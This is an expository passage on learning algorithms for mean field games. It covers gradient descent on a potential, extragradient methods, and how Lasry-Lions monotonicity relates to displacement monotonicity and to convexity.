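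Even separate snapshots could work if everyone uses the same feedback strategy, because the joint distribution of positions and actions at each moment then shows which action players take in each position they reach. An observer who knows how the noise behaves can simulate this strategy for every starting point and noise path, and average the actions over rounds. This fails when players in the same position act differently, for instance because of habits or private information. The observer then needs players' names or some other way to tell the types of player apart.

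Meynard also suggests using the rule with a black box, a program that takes any joint distribution of states and actions and returns optimal trajectories, so that the learner would not need to know the costs. Records of real behaviour are less suitable because they show how people responded to what they expected at the time, whereas the algorithm needs responses to its own successive beliefs.

### Can the convexity assumptions be weaker?

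Meynard tried to remove the assumption of convexity in a player's own state, but succeeded only in special cases, such as when the departure from convexity is small relative to the length of the game. It is unknown whether the learning rule itself requires the assumption.

Another method in the same paper does without it. A planner who wants to minimise the potential repeatedly adjusts everyone's actions in the direction that lowers it fastest:

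αⁿ⁺¹ = αⁿ − ηₙ∇𝒥(αⁿ).

This is gradient descent, where the gradient at each moment compares the marginal cost of a player's current action with its marginal effect on later costs, holding the crowd fixed. Under the same conditions on the step sizes, the gradient tends to zero and every limit point is an equilibrium. The theorem requires individual noise and strong convexity in the action, but not strong convexity in the state. Meynard proves it only without common noise. The planner may stop at an equilibrium that does not minimise the potential.

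The other open question concerns games without a potential, and whether displacement monotonicity is enough for the new rule to converge. Mészáros and Mou (2021), in *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity*, define this condition for a final cost g by

E[ (∇g(X, μ) − ∇g(Y, ν)) · (X − Y) ] ≥ 0

for any random positions X and Y with distributions μ and ν. Here ∇g is the marginal cost of changing one's own position. Roughly, if we pair the members of two populations in any way, the member who is further in some direction tends to have the higher marginal cost of going further still. A similar condition applies to running costs and includes actions.

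For a cost with a potential, *Mean Field Games of Controls* (2022) relates both kinds of monotonicity to convexity. Lasry-Lions monotonicity means that the potential is convex when we mix distributions, and displacement monotonicity means that it is convex when we average the positions of individual players. Neither condition implies the other. If each player's cost is half the squared distance between their position and the crowd's average, the Lasry-Lions sum is minus the squared difference between the two crowds' averages. This can be negative, so the cost violates Lasry-Lions monotonicity. It still satisfies displacement monotonicity, because the displacement sum is the variance of X − Y, where X and Y are the positions of players from the two crowds. Conversely, a private cost with two separate low points leaves the Lasry-Lions sum at zero but violates displacement monotonicity, because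 it is not convex.

Meynard expects the exploitability argument of Perrin and colleagues to extend to the new rule if the game is Lasry-Lions monotone and costs are convex in each player's own state and action. Together, these assumptions imply displacement monotonicity. For the final cost, convexity gives

∇g(X, μ) · (X − Y) ≥ g(X, μ) − g(Y, μ),

along with a matching inequality for ν. Adding the two and taking the average gives the Lasry-Lions sum as a lower bound on the displacement sum. What remains unknown is whether displacement monotonicity is enough by itself.

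It is enough for a different learning rule, in a slightly stronger form. Eight months earlier, Meynard (2026), in *Extragradient methods for mean field games of controls and mean field type FBSDEs*, studied a method that takes two steps per round. Let v(α) be the marginal cost to each player of changing its actions when everyone uses α. Players first try a small improvement β, then go back and use the marginal costs at β to make the actual change:

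β = αⁿ − γv(αⁿ), αⁿ⁺¹ = αⁿ − γv(β).

The stronger condition requires the displacement sum for running costs to be at least a fixed multiple of the squared difference in actions. If the step size γ is small enough, the squared error of the average trial action falls like 1/n. With a still smaller γ, the error in the latest action shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every round. Common noise does not change these rates. The proof does not apply to fictitious play, where players move towards a full best response instead of following marginal costs.
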